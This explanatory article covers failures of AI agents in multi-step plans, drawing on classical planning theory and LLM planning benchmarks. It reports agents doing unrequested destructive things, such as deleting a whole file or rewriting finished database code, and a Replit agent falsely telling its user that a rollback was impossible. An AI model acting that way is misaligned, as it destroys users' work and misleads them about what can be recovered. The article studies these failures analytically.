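# Interaction effects and partial failure in AI-generated multi-step plans

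## What a multi-step plan is, and two ways it goes wrong

A multi-step plan is an ordered list of actions that together should achieve a goal. Computer scientists have written programs that make such plans since around 1970, at first mostly for robots and puzzles. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, now do a growing share of this work, for tasks such as moving files, changing server settings and placing orders. The *planner* is whatever chooses the sequence of actions, here usually a language model. The *agent* is the model together with the software that lets it call tools and receive their results.

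A plan can fail even when every action in it looks sensible. The planner may misjudge how one action changes what the next one does. Or a step may fail, fully or partly, and the agent continues as if it had worked. System administrators made both mistakes long before language models existed.

### The Gemini CLI incident

A much-repeated example comes from July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line (the window in which a user types instructions to the operating system). He called himself a "curious product manager" and not a developer, according to a Mashable report that Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* excerpts. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the folder's contents to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The account is his alone. Much of the exchange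 survives in quotations on frontpage, a site that mirrors the Hacker News discussion of his post, and it ran roughly like this:

1. The agent could not rename the folder it was running in. It proposed a detour: make a new folder, then move the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The command `mkdir` creates a folder, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder.
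4. It listed the old folder. The files had gone but the subfolders were still there, because on Windows this form of the command moves only files. The agent then set about moving the subfolders separately.
5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to put everything back. The agent searched, found nothing, and printed a long apology that called the loss "irreversible".

Gupta then published an explanation, which WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retold. In this account, `mkdir` failed and the agent did not detect the failure. Windows renames a file when the destination of a `move` does not exist, so each file in turn was renamed "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the previous one, until only one file remained. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this account based on that one news report. OECD's *Google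 Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) does the same more loosely, with an AI-generated summary that mentions irreversible data loss.

This explanation is almost certainly wrong. Gupta warned that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had worked the analysis out with the help of AI. He cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming behaviour, but Microsoft's page for `move` doesn't describe it. By default, the command asks before it overwrites a file, except inside a batch script. The command's built-in help, which a user posted on CodeProject, lists renaming as an option only when moving a single file. Several commenters on Hacker News said that moving many files to a missing destination stops with an error. One disagreed and claimed that Windows creates the missing folder, but that would not destroy anything either. If the files had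 overwritten each other, the last one should have remained under the folder's name, but nobody found it.

The files later turned up. Near the end of the thread on frontpage, a commenter quotes a later message from Gupta's bug report to Google: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." He apologised for the alarm but maintained that the bug was still real for users. The quotation should be treated with some caution, because it is second-hand and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* describes his GitHub post as "now-deleted". But it fits the technical objections far better than the overwriting story does. The AI Incident Database still had the uncorrected version in June 2026.

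Nobody has established whether `mkdir` failed. One commenter guessed that it succeeded, but that `..` pointed somewhere other than the desktop because the agent was running from a linked location. That would be consistent with files turning up at the top of the C: drive, though no one in the thread reports testing it. Either way, the agent moved a folder's worth of files to a location it had never checked, and afterwards neither the agent nor the user could tell where they were.

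The overwriting pattern does occur elsewhere. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a post on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that was asked to rename hundreds of images on a Mac. The agent wrote a loop that built each new name from a variable that the command shell bash fills in but another shell, zsh, normally leaves empty. The loop ran in zsh, so every image got the same name and only the last survived. This too is one person's report, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on odd behaviour by the operating system.

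### States, actions and valid plans

Four terms help explain what went wrong in these two cases. The *state* is everything about the world that the plan depends on at a given moment. In Gupta's case, it was which files and folders existed and where. An *action* is one step that can change the state, such as a single command. Its *preconditions* are what must be true for the action to be possible or safe, and its *effects* are what it makes true or false, intended or not.

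A planning problem then has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function γ that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, a start state s₀, and a goal G. In the simplest version a state is just a list of the facts that hold, and G is a list of facts that must hold at the end. Each action a comes with a list of preconditions pre(a), a list add(a) of facts it makes true, and a list del(a) of facts it makes false. The action is *applicable* in state s if every fact in pre(a) is also in s. Carrying it out gives

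γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means: strike out the facts the action destroys, then write in the ones it creates.

A plan is a sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Running it produces states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where each sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The plan is *valid* if every aᵢ is applicable in sᵢ₋₁ and the last state sₙ contains every fact in G.

In the detour that Gemini CLI proposed, the files start in the project folder and nothing exists at the destination. The action `mkdir` requires an unused name and adds the fact "there is a folder at the destination". The action `move` requires that fact, deletes "the files are in the project folder" and adds "the files are at the destination", so it becomes applicable only after `mkdir`. The plan was therefore a valid way of moving the files, at least on paper, and a reviewer who read the two commands would have had little reason to object.

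Real systems depart from this picture in two ways. First, a textbook action does not run if its preconditions fail, but a real command often runs anyway and does something else. Commenters on Hacker News tried the Linux counterpart of `move` with a destination folder that did not exist. The command failed when given three files, but when given one, it renamed the file without warning and returned the code for success. The definition of a precondition includes the words "or safe" because a command can still run when the folder is missing and do the wrong thing.

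Second, γ acts on the true state s, to which the agent has no direct access. The agent has only a running estimate, b. Unless it looks at the world after a step, it can update b only by assuming that the step had its usual effects. A plan that is valid from b may be invalid from s.

### Interaction effects and partial failures

An *interaction effect* is a consequence of two or more actions together that nobody could predict by looking at each action separately. The Cursor case is the clearer example. Renaming one image to a strange name does no harm, because its owner can rename it again, but renaming a second image to the same name destroys the first. In Gupta's case, `mkdir` and `move` interact. Where the files end up depends on what `mkdir` left behind, and the text of the `move` command doesn't show this dependence.

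A *partial failure* occurs when some of a plan's effects have happened and others have not. When Gupta looked, the files had left the project folder, but the new folder was not where the agent had estimated it to be. The agent relied on the same false estimate when it tried to undo the damage, so it searched for a folder that was not there and wrongly concluded that the data was gone. ITPro describes a similar incident at the coding platform Replit the same month, in which the agent told its user that his database could not be rolled back, but the rollback then worked.

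Each kind of failure can occur without the other. In the Cursor case, every rename succeeded, so there was no failed step to notice. If an agent sends three unrelated emails and one bounces, the plan has partially failed, but there was no interaction to misjudge. The two often occur together because later steps usually depend on the effects of earlier ones. For example, a missing folder is a nuisance by itself but becomes dangerous when the next command depends on it.

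Many agent accidents are neither interaction effects nor partial failures. Another commenter on frontpage had asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, to remove one function from a file, and it deleted the whole file. That was a single mistaken action. The command was wrong whatever came before or after it, and anyone could have seen this by comparing it with the request. A different user had given Claude a list of tasks, and it took up one that he had already ticked off, deleted the finished database code and began to rewrite it. The goal was wrong, but the steps suited it well enough, so checking how they fitted together would not have revealed a problem. Both examples are anecdotes from a discussion thread, so they illustrate such accidents but are not evidence of how often they happen. To find an interaction effect, by contrast, someone has to follow the state through the sequence,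 and to find a partial failure, someone has to compare the expected state with the real one.

### Fixed plans and plans that change

The definition of a valid plan assumes that the planner settles the whole sequence in advance. In some agents, the model does write out every step before the software runs them in order. This lets a person read the plan before anything happens, but each step after the first depends on a prediction of how the earlier steps will turn out.

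Most coding agents choose one action, read the result, and choose again. They follow a rule that maps what they have seen so far to a next action, so the full sequence of actions exists only once they finish. In principle, each observation can correct the agent's estimate b of the actual state s.

How much revising a plan repairs depends on where the agent looks. Gemini CLI listed the old folder, saw that the subfolders were still there, and revised its plan to try moving them too. But it did not check the folder the files were supposed to have reached. WinBuzzer, following Gupta's analysis, calls the missing precaution a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at what one has just changed to confirm that the change took place. This part of his analysis holds up, although the account of overwriting does not. The agent also repeatedly stated that it could see only files inside the project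 directory, and the destination was outside it. If that was accurate, the agent could change a part of the disk that it could not inspect.

### The database move

Mistakes can do more harm when an agent moves a database than when it manages files. Suppose an online shop keeps its customer and order records in a database on an ageing server, and an agent has to move them to a new server. The plan has five steps.

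| Step | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the data | A readable database; enough space on separate storage | A copy exists of the records as they stood at that moment |
| 2. Stop new writes | Control over every program that writes to the database | The records stop changing; customers can browse but not order |
| 3. Copy the data | Writes stopped; a reachable new server with enough space | The new server holds the same records as the old one |
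| 4. Switch traffic to the new server | A complete copy; a new server that accepts connections | The shop reads from and writes to the new server; orders resume |
| 5. Delete the old storage volume | A complete copy; no program still using the old volume; a backup kept elsewhere | The old records are gone, and so is the bill for storing them |

In the start state, the records are on the old server, the shop uses that server, and customers can order. The goal is that all the records are on the new server, the shop uses it, customers can order, and the old volume no longer exists. The plan is valid because, if each step has the effects listed in the table, the next step's preconditions are met and the final state meets the goal.

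The definition is also fragile, because it depends on which facts somebody thought to write down. Suppose the agent writes the backup to the old storage volume because that volume has free space. Steps 1 and 5 both succeed, but together they leave the shop with no backup. This is an interaction effect. If the description of step 5 leaves out the need for a backup elsewhere, the plan still counts as valid, because the goal never mentions a backup.

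Or suppose that the copy in step 3 stops nine-tenths of the way through and the copying tool returns no error, which makes it a *silent failure*. The agent switches the traffic, and most pages of the shop load normally because most of the records are there. The agent then deletes the old volume, which held the only complete set. This time the backup from step 1 is safe on separate storage, but it was made before writes stopped. If the missing tenth includes the newest orders, any placed between steps 1 and 2 are lost.

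## How one action changes the effect of another

Some interactions between actions are the purpose of a plan, while others make it fail. There are several kinds, and a reviewer needs to look for something different in each.

### Kinds of interaction

One action may *enable* another. Unlocking a door lets someone walk through it, and in the database move, stopping new writes keeps the records from changing while the agent copies them. Every useful plan contains interactions like this, and they cause problems only when the enabling step fails or happens too late.

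An action may also destroy something that another action needs. In *The Qualification Problem*, Thielscher imagines a robot that can glue a toy block to a table or move it onto another block. The robot can do either at first, but it can't move the block after gluing it down. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, calls this a "deleted-condition interaction" because one action deletes a condition that the other depends on.

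Sometimes two actions work in either order, but the result depends on which comes first. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes two electrical switches with a spring between them. Closing one pushes the other open, so only the one closed last stays closed. The database move has a less obvious case. The agent makes the backup and then stops new writes, so the backup lacks any orders that customers place in between. If it stopped writes first, the backup would be complete, but the shop couldn't take orders while the backup ran.

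Two actions may draw on the same resource. *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) gives the example of a living room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. Putting a television on one duct or a newspaper on the other does no harm, but doing both makes the room stuffy.

An action may have an indirect effect that nobody listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon moves too. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room to get the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had the information that the bomb was there, but didn't infer that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb. An agent that deletes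 a storage volume containing the only backup makes much the same mistake.

Finally, some effects occur only in certain states. Thielscher describes a lamp with two switches that lights only when both are closed. Closing the left switch lights the lamp if the right one is already closed, and otherwise changes only the switch's position. An earlier action on the right switch therefore determines what closing the left one does. The Linux command that renames a file when its destination folder is missing depends on the state in the same way.

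These kinds overlap. Deleting the old volume destroys the backup, but it does so indirectly, and only if the backup is there.

### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known example of a harmful interaction, the Sussman anomaly, uses three toy blocks. Gerald Sussman described it during his doctoral research in the early 1970s.

A robot has to build a tower from three blocks, with red on green and green on blue. At the start, blue is on red, and green is by itself on the table. The robot can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

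The goal has two parts, "red on green" and "green on blue". An obvious method is to finish one part and then start on the other. Suppose the robot begins with "red on green":

1. It moves blue to the table, because red can't move while blue is on top of it.
2. It moves red onto green, which completes this part of the goal.
3. It now has to put green onto blue, but red is on top of green. It must take red off again, which undoes the part it had finished.

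Beginning with "green on blue" doesn't help:

1. The robot moves green onto blue, which completes this part in a single move. Blue is still on red, so red is now at the bottom of a stack of three.
2. It has to put red onto green, but first it must free red by taking off green and then blue. This separates green from blue again.

The plan that works has three moves: blue to the table, green onto blue, red onto green. The first and third moves are needed for "red on green", and the second for "green on blue". A planner that completes one part of the goal before starting the other, as several planning programs of the early 1970s did, can't produce this plan.

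Each half of the plan correctly and efficiently achieves its own part of the goal, and a reviewer who saw only that half would approve it. The same problem can occur whenever people or programs split a job into parts, plan each part correctly, and run the parts one after another.

### Causal links and threats

Planning researchers dealt with the anomaly by having the planner record why each step is in the plan. A *causal link* connects a step A that supplies a fact p to a later step B that needs it, so p is in both add(A) and pre(B). A third step C is a *threat* to the link if p is in del(C) and the plan allows C to run between A and B.

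*Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (Younes, 2003) gives the standard repairs. The planner can place C before A (*demotion*), so that A restores the fact in time for B, or place C after B (*promotion*), when B has already used the fact.

To apply this to a whole plan, the planner adds an imaginary first step that supplies every fact true in the start state and an imaginary last step that requires every fact in the goal.

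In the block puzzle, nothing is on green at the start, and this must still be true when the robot moves green onto blue. Moving red onto green would make it false, so that move threatens the link between the start state and the green move. The red move can't come before the start, so it must come after the green move. Moving green onto blue, in turn, threatens the fact that nothing is on blue, which the robot needs when it moves blue to the table, so the robot must move blue first. These two repairs leave the only order that works: blue to the table, green onto blue, then red onto green.

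The database move has a similar link. Stopping writes keeps the records from changing, which the copying step requires. Switching traffic to the new server lets orders resume, so the records start changing again. The switch therefore has to come after the copy.

The backup is a harder case. If the agent has put it on the old volume, deleting that volume threatens any link that relies on the backup. Whether reordering helps depends on what the shop wants the backup for. If the staff only want to compare it with the records on the new server, the comparison is step B, and the agent can repair the plan by deleting the volume afterward.

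If the shop's goal includes having a backup at the end, the deletion can't go after the goal. It can't go before the backup either, because the agent reads the records for the backup from the old volume. No order works, so the planner has to change something else. Younes describes a third repair, *separation*, for plans that don't yet specify which object an action applies to. If the plan sends the backup to some unspecified volume V, the planner can require that V not be the old volume.

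*Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links* uses *disabling* a threat to mean preventing the circumstances in which a harmful effect occurs. Deleting the volume destroys the backup only if the backup is on it, so disabling this threat leads to the same fix, keeping the backup elsewhere.

However, if nobody has written down that the shop needs a backup, there is no link to protect, so the planner finds no threat.

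### Pairs, orders and partial plans

Checking a plan for interactions by brute force quickly becomes impractical as steps are added, because a plan with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) possible orders.

| Steps | Pairs | Groups of three | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 2.4 quintillion |

A 20-step plan has 190 pairs of steps, which a person could look at in an afternoon. Trying every order of the 20 steps would take a computer about 77 years at a billion orders a second.

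*Partial-order planning* avoids checking every possible order of the steps. The planner starts with no fixed order and adds a constraint, such as "the copy comes before the switch", only when a causal link or a threat requires one. It stops when every precondition has a link and no step can threaten any of the links. Every order that respects the constraints is then valid.

This saves a lot of work. A plan with 20 steps and three preconditions per step has about 60 links. Comparing each link with every other step takes fewer than 1,200 comparisons, and the goal adds only a few more. Finding the plan can still require a long search, because the planner may try many actions and repairs that lead nowhere, but it doesn't have to search through orderings that make no difference.

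In the five-step database move, the agent must stop writes before it copies, copy before it switches traffic, and switch traffic before it deletes the old volume. The backup only has to come before the deletion, so it can go in any of four places. Four of the 120 possible orders therefore satisfy the constraints.

In three of those four orderings, the backup includes every customer order placed on the old server. In the other, the backup comes first and misses any orders placed before writes stop. A partial-order planner would still treat all four as equally good, because its guarantee covers only the facts in the plan's description. That description specifies only "a backup", and all four orderings provide one.

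### Shared resources and a measure of interaction

The usual check for threats looks for a single step that removes a fact. Some harms occur only when two steps combine, even though neither step removes anything important by itself.

Suppose the shop's website runs on three servers. Each can carry 50 units of traffic, so together they can carry 150, and the current load is 90. An agent plans to install updates, which requires taking a server out of service. With any one server out, the other two can carry 100 units, which is enough. With two out, the last server can carry only 50, leaving 40 units unserved. Someone who checks each removal against the current state, when all three are running, will approve both.

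A simple formula shows how much of the harm comes from the combination. Let h be the harm, which in this case is the amount of traffic the servers can't carry. Let a and b be the removal of two different servers. Then

I(a,b) = h(a,b) − h(a) − h(b) + h(none)

where h(a,b) is the harm when both servers are out, h(a) and h(b) are the harms when only one is out, and h(none) is the harm when all three are running. The last term is there because h(a) and h(b) each include any harm that was present already, so subtracting both removes it twice. Statisticians use the same calculation to find interactions in experiments with two treatments.

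For the three servers, I(a,b) = 40 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 40, so the whole overload comes from combining the two actions. The ducts in Winslett have the same structure. If a stuffy room counts as a harm of 1, the interaction from blocking both ducts is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

The result depends heavily on the state in which the agent acts:

| Load | Harm with one server out | Harm with two out | I(a,b) |
|---|---|---|---|
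| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 120 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

At a load of 50, the actions don't interact because one server is enough. At 150, the harm is greatest, but the actions still don't interact because each removal does 50 units of harm whether or not the other has happened. The formula therefore measures the error from judging the two actions separately and adding up the results, not how dangerous they are. An agent that tested both removals on a quiet night, at a load of 50, would find no interaction and could still overload the site the next day.

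The measure can also be negative. If two actions delete the same file, each destroys one file on its own, and together they still destroy only one, so I(a,b) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

The formula leaves out order and timing. The servers overload only if the two outages overlap, so there is no harm if the agent restores the first server before it takes out the second. The formula also covers only pairs. At a load of 40, the agent can safely take out any two of the three servers, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but taking out all three leaves no server to handle the load. Checking all groups of three, four and more soon becomes impractical too, so software testers use covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination up to a chosen size.

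### Why a list of effects is never complete

Causal links and interaction measures both depend on knowing what each action needs and does. Researchers who tried to write this down in formal logic ran into three problems, which Winslett defines. The *frame problem* is to say which facts stay true when an action happens. The *ramification problem* is to say which other facts must change. The *qualification problem* is to say when it is reasonable to assume that an action will succeed.

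John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. It should now be blue and in the garden. But the two rules prove only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object also changes its colour.

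One solution is to add a rule for every property that an action doesn't change. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. The usual alternative is to assume that nothing changes unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The formula γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a) includes this assumption, since any fact in s that is in neither del(a) nor add(a) carries over to the next state.

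The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical version of the problem as "more-or-less solved", because several logical systems now handle the assumption properly. But the assumption gives correct results only if the list of changes is complete. Moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, for example, and somebody has to put that on the list. A program that updates only the facts listed as changing would record the tea-cup's new position but still record the spoon as being in the cupboard.

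Asking the program to consider everything doesn't work either. In Dennett's story, the designers respond to the accident with the wagon by building a robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next model sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and its bomb goes off while it is still listing the thousands it should ignore. The robots are invented, but real planners face the same difficulty. A planner has to ignore nearly everything to finish in time, and nobody has a general rule for what it can safely ignore.

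The ramification problem concerns chains of effects. Thielscher describes someone flipping a switch, which turns off a light. In the dark, another person walks into a chair, which falls into a television set. The television implodes and sets off the fire alarm. He suggests treating everything that happens before anyone can intervene as part of a single change of state, so a fast chain of automatic reactions counts as an effect of the action that started it.

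A designer could in principle list every indirect effect for every situation, but the list grows exponentially. If one switch belongs to n circuits, each with its own lamp and a second switch, describing every result of flipping the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules. Ten circuits require 2,048 rules, and the designer may have to rewrite all of them after discovering a new dependency.

One general law for each circuit, such as "the lamp is on exactly when both switches are closed", is much shorter to write, and the program can derive the indirect effects from it. However, such a law doesn't distinguish causes from effects. Suppose the right switch is closed, the left one is open and the lamp is off. Closing the left switch should light the lamp, but the law would also hold if the lamp stayed off and the right switch sprang open. Thielscher therefore adds causal statements, such as "closing the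 left switch causes the lamp to light, provided that the right switch is closed". The program first calculates the direct effect of an action, then applies these statements one by one until the state is consistent.

Even a correct set of laws can allow more than one outcome. In Winslett's example, a newspaper lies on one of a room's two air ducts, and a robot moves the television onto the other. Either the room becomes stuffy, or the newspaper blows off its duct and the room stays fresh. Both outcomes fit the description of the room, which lacks the information about airflow needed to choose between them.

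The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing all of an action's preconditions. McCarthy's *Circumscription* illustrates it with an old puzzle in which six people have to cross a river in a rowboat. Crossing requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Somebody can always add another condition, such as that the boat must not leak or that no sea monster may swallow it. A rule that listed every condition would be useless, because the planner could never confirm that they all held.

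Checking more carefully doesn't remove the difficulty. Thielscher discusses the standard example of a potato in a car's tail pipe, which stops the engine from starting. A driver could check the tail pipe before every trip, but someone might put a potato in while the driver walked round to the front door. He also distinguishes actions that can't happen from actions that happen without their usual effect. A robot may be unable to lift a block, or it may lift the block and then drop it. The second kind of failure is more dangerous for an agent that doesn't check the result.

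The usual answer to the qualification problem is another assumption, that an action will work unless there is evidence of an obstacle. McCarthy's method, circumscription, has the program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. This works well for single actions, but in 1987 Vladimir Lifschitz found that it can fail when one action creates the obstacle to another. In the glued block example, the sensible prediction is that the robot glues the block down and then can't move it. But a program that only avoids unnecessary obstacles could equally conclude that the block was mysteriously stuck at the start, so the robot couldn't glue it, and that it then came free. Each story involves one obstacle, so the program has no basis for choosing between them and can't predict that even the first action will succeed.

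Thielscher solves this by having the program assume that an obstacle is absent unless something has caused it. Gluing a block causes it to be stuck, but nothing would have caused it to be stuck before then. The program then makes the sensible prediction, but it should give up its assumption if an action unexpectedly fails, which it can do only if it notices the failure.

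## Why language models misjudge the effects of a sequence

A language model writes a plan as text, rather than applying a formula such as γ(s, a) to a list of facts. It can account for the effect of each step on the next only through what it learned in training and what its prompt contains. Researchers can test how well this works because a plan for a fully described task is either valid or invalid. Their results seem contradictory at first, since some models write valid plans of several hundred steps while others regularly break a stated precondition in much shorter ones.

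### Tasks with every effect written down

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models can plan. It tested models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. A domain is a small artificial world with its own actions, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The models received each task in PDDL, a standard notation that lists the preconditions and effects of every action. They had to write out the whole plan without tools, and a validator then replayed it step by step.

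Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of three conventional planning programs, solved 234 when given half an hour per task. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, an older planning program, solved 204.

On PlanBench, a benchmark that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022 and 2023, earlier models wrote plausible plans that failed when checked, even in puzzles with at most five blocks. The new tasks include puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Several of the newer models' valid plans exceed 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729. Valid plans that long can't be produced by luck, so at least in these domains, the models can work out how one action changes the next.

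Results differed widely between domains, though, which the total doesn't show. In Spanner, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 both solved all 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Rovers (16 to 31) and Sokoban (15 to 22). Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which a worker can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there and one early push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. This would make sense if interactions between steps were the main difficulty, but eight domains are too few to establish that.

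The models' written reasoning also shows that a valid plan doesn't always require skill with interactions. In the block puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table first and then built the towers from the bottom up. This method solves the Sussman anomaly without analyzing threats, because once all the blocks are on the table there is no finished part to undo. The plans can be longer than necessary, but the test accepted any valid plan. An operator moving a live database can't start by taking everything apart in this way.

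Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the names of all the actions, objects and facts with random strings. The logic of each task stayed the same, so the planning programs' scores didn't change. The models' scores fell:

| Model | Tasks solved with normal names | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

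With the names disguised, GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks, although the description still listed every effect. It had evidently been using the names as well as the definitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on the names much less. Its reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, perhaps because it had seen them in training. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never identified, so recognition can't account for most of its score.

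Relying on names is a problem in practice because names can mislead. For example, a volume with "test" in its name may hold live data. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test names that suggest the wrong effect. Such names could do more damage than random strings, which only remove the help that a good name gives.

### Planning in advance and acting step by step

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues report a much less flattering result in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, a preprint from October 2026. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, each with a hidden PDDL version for checking the answers. Forty of the tasks had a solution and ten did not.

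One of the easier tasks has two servers that share three portions of web traffic. The first server handles one portion, the second handles another, and nobody has assigned the third. The goal is to have all three on the first server and the second server switched off. Switching off the second server is part of the goal and the server is running, so it looks like a reasonable place to start. However, a server can be switched off only when it carries no traffic. The shortest valid plan has four steps:

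1. Take the second portion off the second server.
2. Assign it to the first server.
3. Assign the third portion to the first server.
4. Switch off the second server.

The researchers ran every task in two modes. In the offline mode, the model read the description and wrote a complete plan. In the online mode, an agent called tools one at a time. Some tools only reported information, such as the current state, while another carried out an action and returned only an acknowledgement. An action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt immediately, because such an action could be unsafe in a real system.

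The experiments covered six offline prompting methods and three online agent designs, with four models, for a total of 1,800 attempts. The best offline combination of model and method solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%), and the best online combination solved 16 (40%). Both used GPT-4o. The averages across all combinations were 38% offline and 21% online.

These are old and fairly weak models. The other three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved only 20 of the 360 tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' study. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 would do on the same 50 tasks.

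Between 46% and 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks, depending on the prompt, contained an action that was impossible when the plan reached it. These plans made up 89% of all failed plans. Plans that ran correctly but missed the goal were much rarer. The models' plans usually aimed at the right goal but didn't account for which actions their earlier steps had made possible or impossible.

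Long plans weren't necessarily harder. The delivery tasks needed up to 63 steps and the block puzzles at most 14, but offline success was about 30% in both. The lowest offline success rate, 28%, was in a hospital ward domain whose shortest solutions had between 2 and 11 steps. Moving or discharging a patient leaves a dirty bed, which staff must clean before anyone else can use it. The description lists this side effect, but forgetting it makes even a short plan fail. The domains differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that side effects caused the difficulty.

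The drop from offline to online is harder to explain, since working online should have been at least as easy. An agent could collect the full description with four calls, write the same plan it would have written offline, and carry it out. The call limit left room for every offline plan that succeeded. Only the agent's own actions changed anything, so the plan couldn't go out of date.

The agents requested the state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. An average attempt contained 5.8 actions and half a request for the state. Checking the state would have exposed most of the impossible actions in time, but offline planners can't check it at all and still did better than the agents. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore suspect that the agents fail because they commit to single actions before they have a complete plan, relying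 on beliefs about the state that they seldom check. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, for instance by making the same agents write a full plan first.

Adding a second copy of the model to review each proposed action didn't help either. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer received the same history as the agent and couldn't request the state, so it had no independent way to detect the agent's errors about the state.

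The unsolvable tasks were small changes to solvable ones, such as removing the only delivery truck in the destination city. The models recognised that no plan existed in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. Thirteen of those successes came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick anything up. The models gave up on a solvable task once in 1,440 attempts. An agent that rarely recognises unsolvable tasks is worrying in a live system, because it keeps changing things in pursuit of a goal it can't reach.

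### Rules that models have but don't follow

A model may break a rule because nobody told it the rule, or because it fails to apply a rule it was given. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, found many errors of the second kind. They gave DeepSeek V3 a map of two rooms on a grid of 64 squares and asked for routes from one room to the other. When simply asked, the model produced a route that stayed on the grid and out of the walls in 16 of 100 problems. Sampling five answers and taking the most common one raised this to 59, the best result among the standard methods.

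Kumar and Cohen then ran the model on 60 practice problems and found the first illegal move in each faulty route. For each such move, they added a short example to the prompt listing the legal moves from that square. With these examples, 89 of 100 new routes were valid, and all 89 reached the goal. The map had already contained the same information about walls. They conjecture that the model has trouble retrieving the relevant fact from its prompt at the right moment.

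The grid experiment isn't a perfect test of this idea, because some of the added examples also pointed out the best move. But the examples for a five-block puzzle corrected only illegal actions, and the share of valid plans still rose from 50% to 68%. Reminders about particular situations can therefore help even when the prompt already states the general rule.

Movable objects make the task harder. With the same wall layout and the added examples, the model solved 49% of Sokoban problems that had no boxes and 20% of those with one movable box. Kumar and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra object the model has to track. But a box also introduces dead ends, so a model could track the state perfectly and still fail by not looking far enough ahead. Their results don't separate these two explanations.

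Software tools pose a similar problem. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, built a system in which a language model interprets a user's request and a conventional search program orders the tool calls. To measure what the search program contributed, they replaced it with the language model and kept everything else the same. The model received the goals, the current state, and the preconditions and effects of every available action. It had to return an ordered list of actions, with one chance to repair an invalid list.

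After that chance, the plan was still invalid in 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. A turn is one user message and the agent's work on it. Both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B are comparatively small models that anyone can download. With GPT-5 mini, the search program's advantage nearly disappeared on most of the benchmarks.

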